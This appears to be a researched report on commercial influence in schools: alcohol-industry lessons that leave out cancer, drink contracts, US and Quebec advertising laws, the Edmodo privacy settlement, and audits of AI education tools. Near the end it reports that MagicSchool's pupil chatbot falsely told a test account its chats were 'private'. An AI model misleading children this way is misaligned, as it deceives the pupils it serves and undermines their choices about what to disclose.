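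All three programmes presented young people themselves as the main cause of underage drinking, because they gave in to their friends, made poor choices or could not cope with stress. In one *Smashed* lesson, pupils ranked the things that influence them, with the weather, the news, an argument, friends and Facebook as suggestions. The teacher then asked for the word for when friends influence us. The researchers found advertising mentioned only once in the three programmes, in an optional task for pupils to do at home with their parents. An earlier edition of the *Talk About Alcohol* manual briefly discussed the marketing of sweet alcoholic drinks. The edition they analysed did not, and it used the phrase "responsible drinking" 28 times.

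Cancer was the clearest omission. According to van Schalkwyk and colleagues, the risk of breast and bowel cancer rises steadily with the amount of alcohol a person drinks, even at levels below heavy drinking.

| Programme | Industry money | What pupils or teachers could read about cancer |
|---|---|---|
| *Smashed* | Sponsored by the drinks company Diageo since 2005 | British version: nothing. New Zealand version: mouth and throat cancer only |
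| *Talk About Alcohol* | Corporate partnerships gave the trust 40 percent of its funding in 2017/18 and 21 percent in 2019/20 | Online diagram of a male body: liver cancer only. Manual: several cancers, including breast cancer, but linked to excessive drinking |
| *Drinkaware for Education* | Charity funded by the industry | Primary lesson on harms: nothing. Secondary lesson: "getting cancer", with no types named |

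A fact-checker might have caught the manual's link between cancer and excessive drinking, which is misleading as it stands. But they would have approved the diagram, because alcohol does cause liver cancer, and the lessons on peer pressure, because friends do influence teenagers' drinking.

A worksheet for 14- to 16-year-olds in the *Talk About Alcohol* manual combined omission with framing. Pupils weighed the harms and benefits of alcohol to a community. The harms they had to consider were "alcoholism" and fights, while the benefits were jobs, bars, lively city centres, the drinks industry and the makers of glass and bottles.

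Some criticism of these programmes has been less careful than the study. In the Institute of Alcohol Studies' *Addressing Harmful Industry Influences on Youth Education* (2025), health experts complained to the education secretary that pupils had to consider the statement "drinking alcohol makes you happy." The statement was a prompt in a Drinkaware discussion about fact and fiction. The suggested answers for teachers included that too much alcohol increases anxiety and that drinking has been linked to self-harm and suicide in young people. It is harder to defend the photograph of cheerful drinkers that accompanied the statement in the version for older pupils.

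The three programmes in the study may not be typical. The researchers chose them partly because the industry promoted them, and in two cases because earlier critics had called the providers' materials misleading. They also did not compare the programmes with lessons that had no industry funding. The study is therefore good evidence of what the materials contained, but weaker evidence that industry funding explains that content, since independent courses also teach about peer pressure.

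A company can benefit from a lesson it did not write. According to van Schalkwyk and colleagues, tobacco companies funded and promoted *Life Skills Training*, an independently created drug-prevention course that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended. The course concentrated on decision-making, peer pressure and self-esteem. This suited the companies because, apart from one unit on advertising, it avoided the industry's part in youth smoking. Pupils may well have benefited too, as a systematic review lists the course among the programmes that may reduce young people's drinking.

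Companies can also sponsor a subject close to their business. *Youth washing as a corporate social responsibility tactic of health-harming industries* describes how Woodside Energy, an Australian oil and gas producer, supports Earth science lessons and national science competitions. Such lessons can be entirely accurate and still lead pupils to associate the company with science. Who chose the topic also matters when AI companies provide lessons about AI.

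### How the funders replied

Drinkaware removed the lessons from its website and apologised only for having left them there. In *Drinkware's statement in response to: Distilling the curriculum* (2022), the charity said it had wound the programme down in 2019 and that the lessons no longer reflected its guidance. It also said that more than 130 organisations gave it money without conditions, and that none of them approved any part of its work.

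The other two organisations rejected the criticism. In The Independent's *Pupils taught about alcohol with 'misleading' resources, claims report*, Helena Conibear, the Alcohol Education Trust's chief executive, accused the researchers of "gross misrepresentation." She said she hoped her programme had contributed to a decade of falling underage drinking. Diageo also pointed to that fall and said thousands of young people had explored the dangers of alcohol through *Smashed* without any reference to brands.

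Drinkaware's answer deals with direct control, but a charity can avoid offending its donors without being told to. Diageo's point about brands applies to advertising but does not explain why the British version of *Smashed* left out cancer. The fall in underage drinking proves little about the lessons, since it could have happened without them. Van Schalkwyk and colleagues found no robust independent evidence that any of the three programmes reduced drinking.

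### Effects on pupils' beliefs

Very little is known about whether sponsored lessons change what pupils believe. Multinational Monitor (1992) reports one of the few figures. Northeast Utilities, an American power company, supplied schools in its area with filmstrips, booklets, a teaching kit and a board game about energy, and then surveyed the participants. The company claimed in a brochure that opinions had moved "an average of 20 percent in favor of the utility's position." That would be a large effect, but the company was advertising its own success, and the claim means little without the survey questions or a comparison with pupils who had not taken part.

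Sponsors have reasons to describe the effects differently to different audiences. Lifetime Learning Systems, which wrote lessons for corporate clients in the 1990s, promised them "lasting attitudinal change," according to Consumer Reports. Companies that present their lessons as a public service have to show that pupils benefit. When such programmes have been evaluated, van Schalkwyk and colleagues note, the evaluations have tended to measure reach or awareness rather than pupils' knowledge, beliefs or behaviour. Even the audience figures can be uncertain. The Alcohol Education Trust estimated its audience at more than 700,000 children in over 4,500 schools and other settings by assuming that one whole year group took part in each school.

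These lessons may affect pupils' political views as well as what they drink and buy. In an article for the Institute of Alcohol Studies (2022), the researchers worried that a pupil who learns that alcohol harm comes from poor self-control may grow up to see less reason for higher taxes or limits on advertising. This is plausible, but their study could not test it because they analysed documents, not pupils.

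A fair test would randomly assign some classes to a sponsored lesson and others to the same lesson with the missing facts restored. Some weeks later, researchers would ask both groups what the risks were and who should deal with them. Studies of Channel One at least compared viewers with non-viewers, but the Northeast Utilities brochure and the document analyses offer no such comparison for sponsored lessons.

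### Voluntary guidelines

Educators and companies agreed on standards despite the lack of evidence about effects. In 1982 the Society of Consumer Affairs Professionals in Business, an association whose members work for companies, drew up guidelines with three consumer groups. It updated the guidelines in 1989. According to Consumer Reports, they required accurate and balanced material, a clear statement of any sponsor bias, and references to differing views, and allowed logos only to identify the source. They also required materials to contain all relevant information and not "deceive or mislead by omission."

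In a stricter code published in 1989, an international federation of consumer groups opposed sending unsolicited materials to teachers or pupils and called for independent assessment of all business-sponsored materials. The Milwaukee Principles of 1990 called for schools to hold free materials to the same standards as the ones they bought. The organisers tried and failed to form a coalition of national education associations to endorse the principles.

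On paper, these rules addressed most of the problems in the coal and alcohol lessons, but they were voluntary and nobody was responsible for enforcing them. Consumer Reports found that some schools had procedures for reviewing sponsored materials, but many did not. Only one of the 21 education associations it polled opposed sponsored materials outright, and many thought that districts, supervisors and teachers should set the policy. Education Week acknowledged in 1995 that *Teacher Magazine* often listed free corporate materials without reviewing all of them, assuming that teachers would check for bias. But teachers could reasonably suppose that a respected magazine would not list something misleading.

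The 1995 ratings give a rough idea of how well the guidelines worked, because the raters used them to judge the kits. Thirteen years after the first version appeared, almost four in five kits still contained biased or incomplete information. Scholastic told Consumer Reports that it also had its own guidelines to keep sponsored materials objective and minimally commercial, but it published the coal lesson 16 years later.

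Outside pressure had more effect. The cloth-nappy industry brought together a coalition of environmentalists, which asked the attorneys general of 11 states to investigate *Decision: Earth*, and Procter & Gamble stopped distributing it in early 1994. Scholastic gave way after two days of bad publicity, and Drinkaware took down its old lessons after the study appeared. In each case, someone had to obtain the material, study it closely and complain publicly, and schools had already received it by then. A competitor with money at stake helped organise one of those complaints, but most lessons have no such opponent.

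Some governments have since gone beyond voluntary rules. BMJ Group reported that a campaign in Ireland had led to the removal of alcohol-industry programmes from schools. England's approach is milder. Under the Department for Education's *RSHE statutory guidance* (2025), which covers relationships, sex and health education, schools should check that outside resources are accurate and unbiased, and be "particularly cautious" about organisations with an interest in promoting harmful products such as cigarettes and alcohol. The law firm Stone King (2025) advised schools that the guidance would apply from September 2026 and that they must follow it unless they had a good reason not to.

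Weeks after its publication, the health experts who wrote to the education secretary went further, asking for official guidance that schools should not use any materials funded by harmful industries, including gambling and unhealthy food. According to the Institute of Alcohol Studies, lessons from charities funded by the gambling industry had included how to use a betting slip. Such a rule would spare teachers from having to detect omissions in each lesson. But it would also exclude accurate material, and someone would have to decide which industries count as harmful. Lessons funded by Procter & Gamble, which sells nappies, or Kellogg's, which sells cereals, might still be allowed.

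England's guidance says schools must show parents all the materials used in these subjects if they ask, and any contract term that forbids a school from sharing material with parents is void.

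## Drink contracts, brand names in textbooks and the laws that followed

American lawmakers left sponsored lessons mostly to voluntary guidelines but passed binding rules on commercial activity that an inspector can see, such as a vending machine, a logo or a contract. The rules grew out of disputes over soft drinks, a mathematics textbook and equipment that came with advertisements.

### How drink contracts paid schools

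An exclusive drink contract gives one bottler the sole right to sell its drinks in a school or district, and usually to advertise them there. The school receives a share of sales, called a commission. It may also get a lump sum at signing, a guaranteed minimum, or goods such as a scoreboard. These contracts spread quickly in the late 1990s. *Coca-Cola Cans Exclusive Contracts* (Walsh, 2001) reported that some were worth millions of dollars to a district.

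The US Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO, renamed the Government Accountability Office in 2004), visited 19 schools in California, Michigan and New Mexico. GAO's *Commercial Activities in Schools* (2000) gives the contract terms at the six high schools among them.

| High school | Length | Main payments | Value per pupil per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa Hills, Grand Rapids | 10 years, for 18 districts together | Minimum commission of $20 a pupil, plus $10 a pupil for exclusivity | At least $30 |
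| Los Alamos | 8 years | $24,121 a year for the district whatever the sales; about $82,500 expected | $6.50 guaranteed, $22 expected |
| Hueneme, Oxnard | 6 years | $80,000 over the first three years, plus $17,000 a year in commission | About $12 |
| Millikan, Long Beach | 10 years | $29,284 a year, plus $11,420 towards a scoreboard | About $7 |
| Ludington | 10 years | $12,000 towards a scoreboard, plus about $4,800 a year | About $5 |
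| Cibola, Albuquerque | Informal | A scoreboard, cafeteria banners and ten $1,000 grants for the district's teachers | About $3 |

GAO warned against close comparison, because some figures cover one high school and others average in primary schools, where sales were low.

Commissions gave schools a financial interest in how much their pupils drank. In Los Alamos, less than a third of the expected money was guaranteed regardless of sales. Grand Rapids could count on $785,000 a year but might earn $1.5 million. Colorado Springs District 11, which already sold advertising on its buses, agreed to a sales target. In a 1998 letter to principals, the administrator John Bushey explained that the district had to sell 70,000 cases of Coca-Cola's products in at least one of the first three years to guarantee the schools' payments for the next seven. He advised principals to let pupils buy drinks throughout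 the day and to put the machines within easy reach.

Much of the money came from the pupils. Rethinking Schools' *Soda Contracts* describes a study of Oregon districts in which the contracts brought in $12 to $24 a pupil each year, less than half a percent of school spending. Hillsboro, a district of about 19,000 pupils, signed a 12-year contract with Coke in 1998 for $300,000 and about 30 percent of sales revenue. The district needed customers to spend about $100 for every $30 it earned in commission. A school could fairly argue that this commission was a real gain because teenagers would have bought the drinks at a corner shop anyway. But that defence is weaker for a school that extends its selling hours to meet a quota.

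Some contracts also covered more than the machines. Ludington had to put the bottler's advertisements on its menu boards and scoreboards, and both Ludington and Los Alamos had to buy their cups and carbon dioxide from the same supplier. Molnar and Boninger describe a case at Greenbrier High School in Georgia. In 1998, Coca-Cola was offering $10,000 to the high school with the best plan for marketing its discount cards. To please the company, Greenbrier held a "Coke in Education Day", with about 20 company officials present, and chemistry students analysed the sugar in Coke. The principal suspended a pupil, Mike Cameron, for wearing a Pepsi shirt to the photo session. By his account, she also told him he might have cost the school a lot of money.

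### Who decided, and who kept count

Local officials made most of these decisions. In 2000, GAO found that only 19 states had laws aimed at commercial activity in schools, and in 14 of those states the laws covered only particular activities. School boards generally left the choice to superintendents and principals. Principals usually also decided how to spend the drink money, which helps explain why they valued it. The Grand Rapids guarantee was only about 0.4 percent of the district's budget. But most of a school's budget is committed before the year begins, whereas a principal could spend a commission on field trips or musical instruments.

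Coca-Cola announced in March 2001 that it would stop requiring exclusive contracts. The announcement seems to have made little difference at first. GAO (2005) estimated from a national survey that almost three-quarters of high schools had an exclusive drink contract in 2003–04, along with 65 percent of middle schools and 30 percent of elementary schools. The share of middle schools with one had risen over five years. Some of these contracts probably predated the announcement, since more than a third ran for at least five years. Coca-Cola's promise also did not bind other bottlers.

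Nearly a quarter of high schools with exclusive contracts earned more than $15,000 from them that year, but 15 percent of high school principals did not know how much the contracts had brought in. GAO also found that schools usually had no one person responsible for all the food and drink sold outside official meals. It visited six districts that had replaced unhealthy products with healthier ones. Officials in nearly all of them had faced opposition from people who feared losing revenue, but none of the districts had enough data to show whether revenue had fallen.

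### The 2016 rule on food marketing

Federal officials had tried to restrict soft drinks in schools long before these contracts spread. From 1980, a regulation barred schools from selling soft drinks, chewing gum and some sweets until the last meal period of the day. The National Soft Drink Association sued, and in 1983 an appeals court ruled that the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) could control such sales only in food service areas during meals. In 2004, Congress instead required districts in the federal meal programmes to write "wellness policies" on nutrition and exercise.

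A 2016 rule added marketing to those policies. According to the text on FindLaw, a legal website, a district may allow food and drink advertising on school grounds during school hours only if the products meet the federal nutrition standards for snacks sold in schools. When USDA announced the rule, it cited a study in which 70 percent of elementary and middle school pupils were exposed to food marketing through school.

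The California Department of Education's *Local School Wellness Policy Final Rule* (2026) explains that the rule covers posters, leaflets, prizes, cups, menu boards and the fronts of vending machines. A school cannot put up a poster for a pizza-night fundraiser unless everything on sale at the event meets the standards, even if the event is at a restaurant in the evening. Schools do not have to replace old equipment at once, but they should apply the rule when they buy new equipment or review contracts.

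The rule restricts what a company may advertise but does not restrict exclusive contracts. Because the nutrition standards allow diet soft drinks in high schools, a bottler can keep its machines there and advertise a diet drink on the front. Logos are a harder case because a company may sell both fries and salad under the same one. ChangeLab Solutions' *Restricting Food and Beverage Marketing in Schools* (2017) advised districts to close this gap themselves by allowing a brand's logo only if all the brand's products met the standards or the advertisement showed specific products that did.

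Enforcement starts with the districts, each of which must name an official responsible for compliance, assess its own compliance at least every three years and publish the result. This improves on the confusion GAO found in 2005, but the district that signs a drink contract also assesses whether the advertisements comply.

### Brand names in a mathematics textbook

In 1999, parents and politicians objected to a McGraw-Hill mathematics textbook that used real brands in its problems. In one problem, pupils worked out how long a boy would have to save his allowance to buy a pair of Nike shoes. Education World described a fractions exercise in which pupils calculated how many children preferred a Sony PlayStation to a Sega Saturn. McGraw-Hill said that no company had paid for the mentions and that familiar products made the problems more relevant to pupils. If no company paid, the publisher had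 no obvious conflict of interest, but pupils still saw the brands in a book they had to use.

California passed a law that year which applies whether or not anyone has paid. Under section 60200 of its Education Code, which the legal database Counsel Stack publishes, the state board of education must reject materials that give "unnecessary exposure" to a commercial brand name, product or company logo. The board can make an exception on one of two findings:

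- For text, it must find that the name, product or logo is necessary for an educational purpose, as its own guidelines define one.
- For an illustration, it must find that the name, product or logo is incidental to the picture as a whole.

The Nike problem would probably fail, because the division is the same for unbranded shoes. A media-literacy lesson that analyses a real advertisement could pass, and so could a photograph of a street with a shop sign in the background. Section 60048 of the California Education Code requires district boards to make the same kind of finding before adopting materials that contain brand names.

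Section 60200.2 of the California Education Code also makes an exception for advertising deals. The state board may allow a brand name in teaching material if a district has authorised it in a contract for electronic products that carry advertising. A commercial agreement can therefore replace an educational reason for including the name, although the board can still refuse.

### California's conditions for electronic advertising

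Section 35182.5 governs those contracts. It applies when a contract for electronic products or services "requires the dissemination of advertising to pupils", as Channel One's did. According to the current text on Counsel Stack, a school board may not sign such a contract, or let a school sign one, unless it does all of the following:

1. It enters into the contract at a public hearing that it has announced in advance.
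2. It makes a finding that the product or service is, or would be, an integral part of pupils' education.
3. It makes a finding that the district cannot afford the product or service without allowing the advertising.
4. It tells parents in writing, as part of its normal communications, that the advertising will be used in classrooms or other learning centres.
5. It offers parents the chance to ask in writing that their child not be exposed to the programme containing the advertising. The school must honour the request for that school year, or for longer if the parent says so, and the parent can withdraw it at any time.

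Under these conditions, board members who wanted to adopt Channel One would have had to defend the programme in public as an integral part of education, and parents would have had a legal right to refuse it. But the section does not define "integral" or "cannot afford", and the board that wants the equipment decides whether each term applies. Only a poor district can honestly meet the affordability condition, so the law permits classroom advertising mainly where families have the least money, which is where Channel One was already most common.

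Parents who do nothing consent by default. A pupil whose parents object must miss the whole programme, not only the advertisements. The section does not require the school to provide a substitute.

The same section sets conditions for contracts to sell soft drinks and unhealthy food, and for advertising contracts in general. The board must hold public hearings, use competitive procedures and make the contract available to the public, with no confidentiality clause. The board also may not sign a contract that forbids employees to disparage the other party's goods or services. A teacher can therefore tell a class how much sugar is in a drink without putting the district in breach of contract. Contracts from before 2004 could run until they expired, but boards could not renew them if they conflicted with the section.

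### Quebec's ban and the 2014 UN report

Quebec's law is stricter than California's, which lets a school board authorise advertising if it follows the right steps. Since 1980, Quebec's Consumer Protection Act has prohibited commercial advertising directed at children under 13, in school or out, with exceptions for such things as shop windows and packaging. Schools cannot waive the ban. To decide whether an advertisement is directed at children, a court considers the product, how the advertisement presents it, and when and where it appears. A toy company challenged the ban as a breach of free expression, but the Supreme Court of Canada upheld it in 1989.

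Some evidence suggests that the ban changed what families bought. The economists Tirtha Dhar and Kathy Baylis (2011) compared French-speaking and English-speaking households, with and without children, in Quebec and Ontario. The ban affected French-speaking families in Quebec most, because English speakers saw more advertising from outside the province. Dhar and Baylis estimated that the ban reduced the likelihood of buying fast food in a given week by 13 percent. They studied advertising in general, so their result does not show what a ban confined to schools would achieve. The age limit also leaves out most secondary pupils, who were the main audience for Channel One and main customers of the drink machines.

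In 2014, Farida Shaheed, then the United Nations special rapporteur on cultural rights, went further in a report to the General Assembly, calling on states to ban all commercial advertising and marketing in public and private schools and to keep curricula independent of commercial interests. The ban would apply regardless of students' age, and the curriculum recommendation would cover sponsored lessons even if they contained no advertising. States have no obligation to follow her recommendations.

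### Compliance, and why sponsored lessons escaped

There is little evidence on whether schools obey the American rules. For *Commercial Activities in Schools* (2004), GAO telephoned the seven districts it had visited four years earlier, three of them in California, and found only slight changes. Every high school still sold soft drinks and displayed some corporate advertising. Three schools reported healthier drinks, and three districts reported closer ties with local businesses. Seven districts cannot represent the country, and California's conditions for drink contracts had only just taken effect, but the findings suggest that the early laws had not greatly changed ordinary practice.

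Districts can also misunderstand what a law requires. GAO asked districts for the policies on commercial use of pupils' data that a recent federal privacy law required. Sixty-one districts sent documents, but only 19 of those dealt with the subject. Even a rough count like this would be difficult for section 35182.5, because it does not require boards to report their findings to the state. Textbooks get more systematic attention. The California Department of Education's *Social Content Review* lists brand names and logos among the things reviewers look for.

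Sponsored lessons mostly fell outside these rules. California's textbook law applies when a state or district board adopts material, but a company can send a free kit straight to a teacher. The federal wellness rule exempts materials used for educational purposes in the classroom, which could include a cereal company's lesson on breakfast. California's own ban on advertising unhealthy food covers educational material, but exempts print and digital media that the school does not produce or control. *Administrative Regulation 1325*, from California's Irvine school district, repeats the prohibition on unnecessary brand names in teaching materials, but lets schools approve product rewards for pupils who meet educational goals.

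Lawmakers may also have seen little need to act. Teachers told GAO in 2000 that they used few sponsored materials, and in 2004 none of the seven districts reported using any. The districts' answer is doubtful, because in 2000 GAO had found teachers in several of them using power companies' lessons on saving energy. District officials may not have known what teachers were using. Meanwhile, concern about obesity had drawn attention to food. Of the 25 states that GAO found considering new bills on commercial activity, 24 had bills to restrict unhealthy food and drink.

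Omissions are harder to find than brand names. To enforce a rule against bias, someone would have to decide what a fair lesson on coal or alcohol contains, and sponsors would dispute the decision. A ban on names avoids that dispute, but it can also remove a useful warning. Without the American Coal Foundation's name, the 2011 energy lesson would have had the same omissions, and teachers would have had less reason to look for them.

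## Edmodo and the use of pupils' data for advertising

Edmodo was an American online classroom where teachers set assignments, ran quizzes and exchanged messages with pupils and parents. Any teacher could open a free account and invite pupils to join without approval from a school or district, just as teachers could bring a sponsored kit into class. Edmodo then used data from the pupils' devices to show them advertisements.

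The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that enforces the federal law on children's online privacy, voted 3–0 to refer the case to the Justice Department. The department sued Edmodo in May 2023. Edmodo settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court decided whether they were true.

### What Edmodo collected

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2023), Edmodo had each pupil's name and email address. It also asked for phone numbers until July 2020 and for dates of birth in the following months. Pupils could add their school, location and photograph. The software automatically recorded cookies, device and browser type, and IP address, and used the IP address to estimate the pupil's location.

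Edmodo estimated that about 600,000 American children under 13 used the platform in 2020. It had no policy for deleting pupils' data until March of that year, and by then it had about 36 million pupil accounts, only one million of them active. It then began deleting accounts after two years without use, but the government argued that it had never justified keeping them that long.

Edmodo had a free version and a version that schools paid for under contract, and the government alleged advertising only on the free one. From at least 2018 until September 2022, Edmodo used device identifiers to deliver advertisements and let outside advertising networks collect pupils' IP addresses. The advertisements were contextual, meaning they were matched to the page or service where they appeared. Behavioural advertising, which is based on records of what a person has done, is more intrusive. The government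 alleged that even contextual advertising used children's personal information for something other than education. It did not accuse Edmodo of using pupils' grades or messages to choose advertisements.

### How Edmodo passed the duty of consent to teachers

The FTC's rule under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998 requires a company to get verifiable consent from a parent before it collects personal information from a child under 13. A school may consent on the parents' behalf, or it may pass the company's notice to parents and collect their answers. Edmodo claimed to use both methods, and the government argued that it had used neither properly.

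A school can consent for parents only if the company has told it clearly what data it will collect and why. Edmodo gave no such notice, even to schools that signed contracts. A school's authority to consent also covers only educational uses, so no teacher could have agreed to the advertising on a parent's behalf.

Edmodo handled parental consent through its terms of service, which a teacher could accept without opening them. A paragraph near the bottom of the second page made schools and teachers "solely responsible" for complying with COPPA. Teachers were supposed to get written consent from every parent and keep the forms. The paragraph mentioned a sample permission slip and a page with more information, but linked to neither. Edmodo did not check whether parents had consented, and some schools wrongly told parents that the platform had no advertisements.

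The government treated this transfer of duties as an unfair practice, separate from the privacy violations, because it took up schools' time and left children unprotected. Edmodo announced in August 2022 that it would close its American service but gave no reason, according to THE Journal's *FTC Suit Against Edmodo is a Warning Shot for Ed Tech* (2023). The government said the company had stopped the unlawful conduct only after an investigation began.

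### The penalty and the order

The settlement set a civil penalty of $6 million, or about $10 for each child under 13 who used Edmodo in 2020. The U.S. Department of Justice suspended the penalty because the company could not pay. The full amount becomes due if Edmodo lied about its finances.

The conduct terms, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry of Proposed Stipulated Order* (2023), go further than the fine:

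- Edmodo may not use schools as go-betweens to obtain parents' consent.
- A school may consent for parents only through a written agreement that limits the data to educational purposes, which exclude advertising and building user profiles.
- The agreement must describe all the data and its uses, name a school employee with authority to consent, and leave the school in control of the data.
- Edmodo may not collect more information than a child needs to give in order to take part in an activity.
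- It must destroy data from accounts without valid consent within 60 days.
- It must delete, within 90 days, any model or algorithm that it developed even partly from children's data without valid consent.
- It must delete pupils' data within a year of the end of a school's contract, unless the school asks for a different period.

Edmodo can still ask parents directly for permission to use data in other ways, so the order does not ban all advertising to children. The order binds only Edmodo, although other companies can use it to see how the FTC interprets the law.

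For AI tutors, the most important term may be the requirement to delete models. A company that trains a tutor on unlawfully collected conversations could otherwise pay a fine and keep earning from the tutor. Deletion is easier to apply to a small program that ranks quiz questions than to a large language model, because a developer cannot easily remove one group of pupils' conversations from a trained model and may have to retrain it.

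### COPPA after the 2025 amendments

The Federal Trade Commission's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) amended the regulation under which the government sued Edmodo. Companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes.

The main change for advertising is that a parent who lets a company collect a child's data must now be able to decide separately whether the company may disclose it to third parties. The only exception is for disclosures that are integral to the service, such as one needed to load a game the child has asked for. The FTC stated that disclosures for money, for advertising or for training artificial intelligence are not integral. A company cannot deny a child access to the service because the parent refuses disclosure, and it must identify the third parties in its privacy notice.

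This rule would affect an AI tutor whose operator rents a language model from another company. Sending a child's question to the developer so that the model can answer it is probably integral to the service. If the developer also keeps the question to train its own future models, the operator would need the parent's separate consent. Because the requirement covers only disclosure to others, a company that both develops and runs a chatbot could train on a child's messages with just the parent's general consent.

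The FTC had also proposed detailed rules for schools, including one that would have formalized their power to consent for parents. It left these rules out to avoid conflict with the Department of Education's planned changes to its own rules on school records. Schools can still consent for parents if the data serve only educational purposes, as K-12 Dive reported, but this power rests on FTC guidance. Specialists generally agree that it is unclear how COPPA applies to software in schools, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The FTC also dropped a proposal to limit the use of children's contact details to prompt them to return to a service, persuaded by objections that the limit conflicted with the statute and might restrict free speech.

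### California's SOPIPA and the federal school records law

COPPA protects only children under 13, but California's Student Online Personal Information Protection Act (SOPIPA), in force since 2016, covers pupils throughout their school years. It applies to websites and apps designed and marketed for schools and used mainly for school purposes. Their operators may not use what they learn through the service for targeted advertising, on their own sites or elsewhere. They also may not sell pupils' information, and they may build profiles of pupils only for school purposes. Parents and schools cannot waive these bans by clicking a consent box.

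SOPIPA also applies without a contract, which matters for products that teachers adopt on their own, as they did with Edmodo's free version. In *Fit for Purpose?*, Boninger and Nichols (2025) criticise Colorado's law for exempting many such products as "on demand" services. But SOPIPA leaves "targeted advertising" undefined, so a company could argue that purely contextual advertisements like Edmodo's are lawful. It also exempts general-audience services, even if pupils use them for homework.

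Under the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), a 1974 federal law, schools that receive federal education money generally need a parent's consent to release identifiable information from a pupil's education records. A school can give records to a software company without consent if the company performs a service the school would otherwise perform itself, handles the records under the school's direct control, and uses them only for that service.

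FERPA's main weakness is that it binds schools and reaches companies mostly through their contracts with schools. The main penalty, loss of federal money, would hurt pupils, and the government never imposed it in the law's first four decades. Parents cannot sue under the law. It is also unclear how much of a tutoring conversation counts as an education record. MagicSchool, which sells AI tools to schools, acknowledges in its *Privacy policy* that "certain" information "may be" subject to FERPA. It promises to use identifiable information from education records only for legitimate educational interests, which include providing its service.

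| Law | AI tutor bought by a school | General chatbot used at home |
|---|---|---|
| COPPA (under 13) | The school may consent for parents, but only to educational uses | The company needs a parent's consent if it directs the service at children or knows that the user is under 13 |
| SOPIPA (California) | No targeted advertising, sale of data or non-school profiles | Exempt if the chatbot is for a general audience |
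| FERPA | Protects education records, including those the company keeps for the school | Does not apply |

When a 14-year-old in California asks an algebra question in the school's tutor, SOPIPA therefore forbids the company to use the question to target advertising. If the student asks the same question in a general chatbot at home, none of the three laws applies, but broader consumer laws still do. For example, the FTC can use the federal ban on deceptive practices to act against a company that breaks its own privacy promises.

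### Measurements of data sharing

In 2022, Human Rights Watch published a review of more than 160 education websites and apps that 49 governments had recommended during the pandemic. Its researchers analysed the apps' code and recorded what the websites sent to other companies. About nine in ten products monitored children, or could do so, in ways that put their privacy at risk, and many sent data to advertising companies. Tracking code in an app shows only that the app can collect data. The review also came before AI tutors were common.

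*A child rights audit of GenAI in EdTech* (2025), a London School of Economics (LSE) study by Ayça Atabey, Kim Sylwander and Sonia Livingstone, examined five AI tools used in UK schools. The researchers opened accounts as children of different ages, compared the tools' behaviour with the companies' policies, and used Ghostery, a browser tool that lists the tracking companies on a web page. They ran the tests between December 2024 and February 2025 and repeated them in August 2025.

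| Tool | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| MagicSchool, for teachers and pupils | Advertising and analytics cookies on by default for a 12-year-old doing assigned homework; trackers from Amazon, Google Ads and Intercom |
| Grammarly, a writing assistant | Commercial trackers still active after the user had opted out, despite a promise not to use education accounts' data commercially |
| Microsoft Copilot, a general assistant | Google Ads and other commercial trackers active for a child user |
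| Character.AI, a role-play chatbot | More commercial tracking than its privacy policy described, and no setting to refuse it |
| Mind's Eye, a picture-making tool for disabled users | No privacy policy on its website; available only as an app, which is harder to inspect |

The best-known finding, that adult-website advertisers were tracking children on MagicSchool, is also one of the weakest. It comes from LSE's *Classroom AI apps expose children to porn site trackers* (2025), whose researchers clicked on Intercom in Ghostery and followed its connections to erotic and "friend finder" sites. Intercom sells customer-messaging software to many kinds of website, so the connection may show only that some of its customers are adult sites. It does not prove that any of them received a pupil's data. Atabey and colleagues themselves warn that Ghostery gives a limited view of where data go.

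The finding about default cookies is stronger, because anyone can check it by opening a pupil's account. LSE also announced that none of the five tools complied with UK data protection law, but this is the researchers' legal judgement, and a regulator or court might disagree. The study's funder, the 5Rights Foundation, was campaigning at the time for tighter rules on education technology. The study covered only five tools, chosen partly because evidence about them was available, so it cannot show how common such tracking is.

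The next month, MagicSchool's chief technology officer, Todd Tobin, wrote in *Your questions about MagicSchool AI data privacy, answered* (2025) that the company never sells, stores or trains on personally identifiable information. A company could keep that promise and still allow advertising cookies, which can identify a browser without the pupil's name.

Later work has added more legal analysis than measurement. MediaLaws' *(Un)fairness by design* describes a follow-up study that tests the same five tools against the 15 standards of the UK's design code for children's online services. The EDDS Institute, which audited ten education platforms in 2025 and 2026, warned a UK parliamentary inquiry that schools were adopting technology whose safety and accountability were "assumed, but not demonstrated."

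### What tutoring conversations add

Cookies and clicks show which pages a pupil opened and for how long. Boninger and Nichols describe how companies can use such records, along with test results, to improve their products, strengthen their market position or make money by sharing the data. An AI tutor can collect all this as well as what pupils tell it in their own words. The messages below are invented.

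| | What a pupil might type | What clicks alone would show | What a company could sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | "I thought you add the bottom numbers too" | A wrong answer | A course on fractions |
| Worry | "If I fail on Friday I'll get moved down a set" | A long session late at night | Urgent exam help, before Friday |
| Interest | "Can you explain it with football?" | Nothing | Boots or match tickets |
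| Family circumstances | "Mum lost her job so my tutor stopped coming" | Nothing | A cheap subscription, or a loan to the parents |

Pupils' messages include reasons and dates that a company would otherwise have to guess from behaviour. They can also reveal facts about parents, who may never have used the service. A language model can sort millions of these messages by topic or mood without anyone reading them. The chats could therefore be valuable to advertisers, but the LSE study did not trace their text to any buyer. Atabey and colleagues could not establish whether MagicSchool and Copilot used children's data only for education.

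Pupils may say more if they believe that nobody else will see it. In February 2025, MagicSchool's pupil-support chatbot told a test account run by researchers that their conversations were "private", although the company's policies gave schools access to them. A child given a false assurance cannot sensibly decide what to reveal, even though a school may have good reasons to read the chats, since pupils sometimes disclose bullying or thoughts of suicide.

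Collecting less data, the usual remedy in privacy law, works less well for AI tutors than it did for Edmodo. An online classroom can run without a child's phone number, but a tutor needs information about a pupil's mistakes, such as adding the denominators when she adds fractions, and may teach her better with information about her interests, such as football. Limits on how the company uses what she tells the tutor, and how long it keeps it, therefore matter more. The Edmodo order's definition of personal information covers these mistakes and interests, because it includes anything a company collects online from a child about the child or her parents and combines with an identifier, such as a name or IP address.

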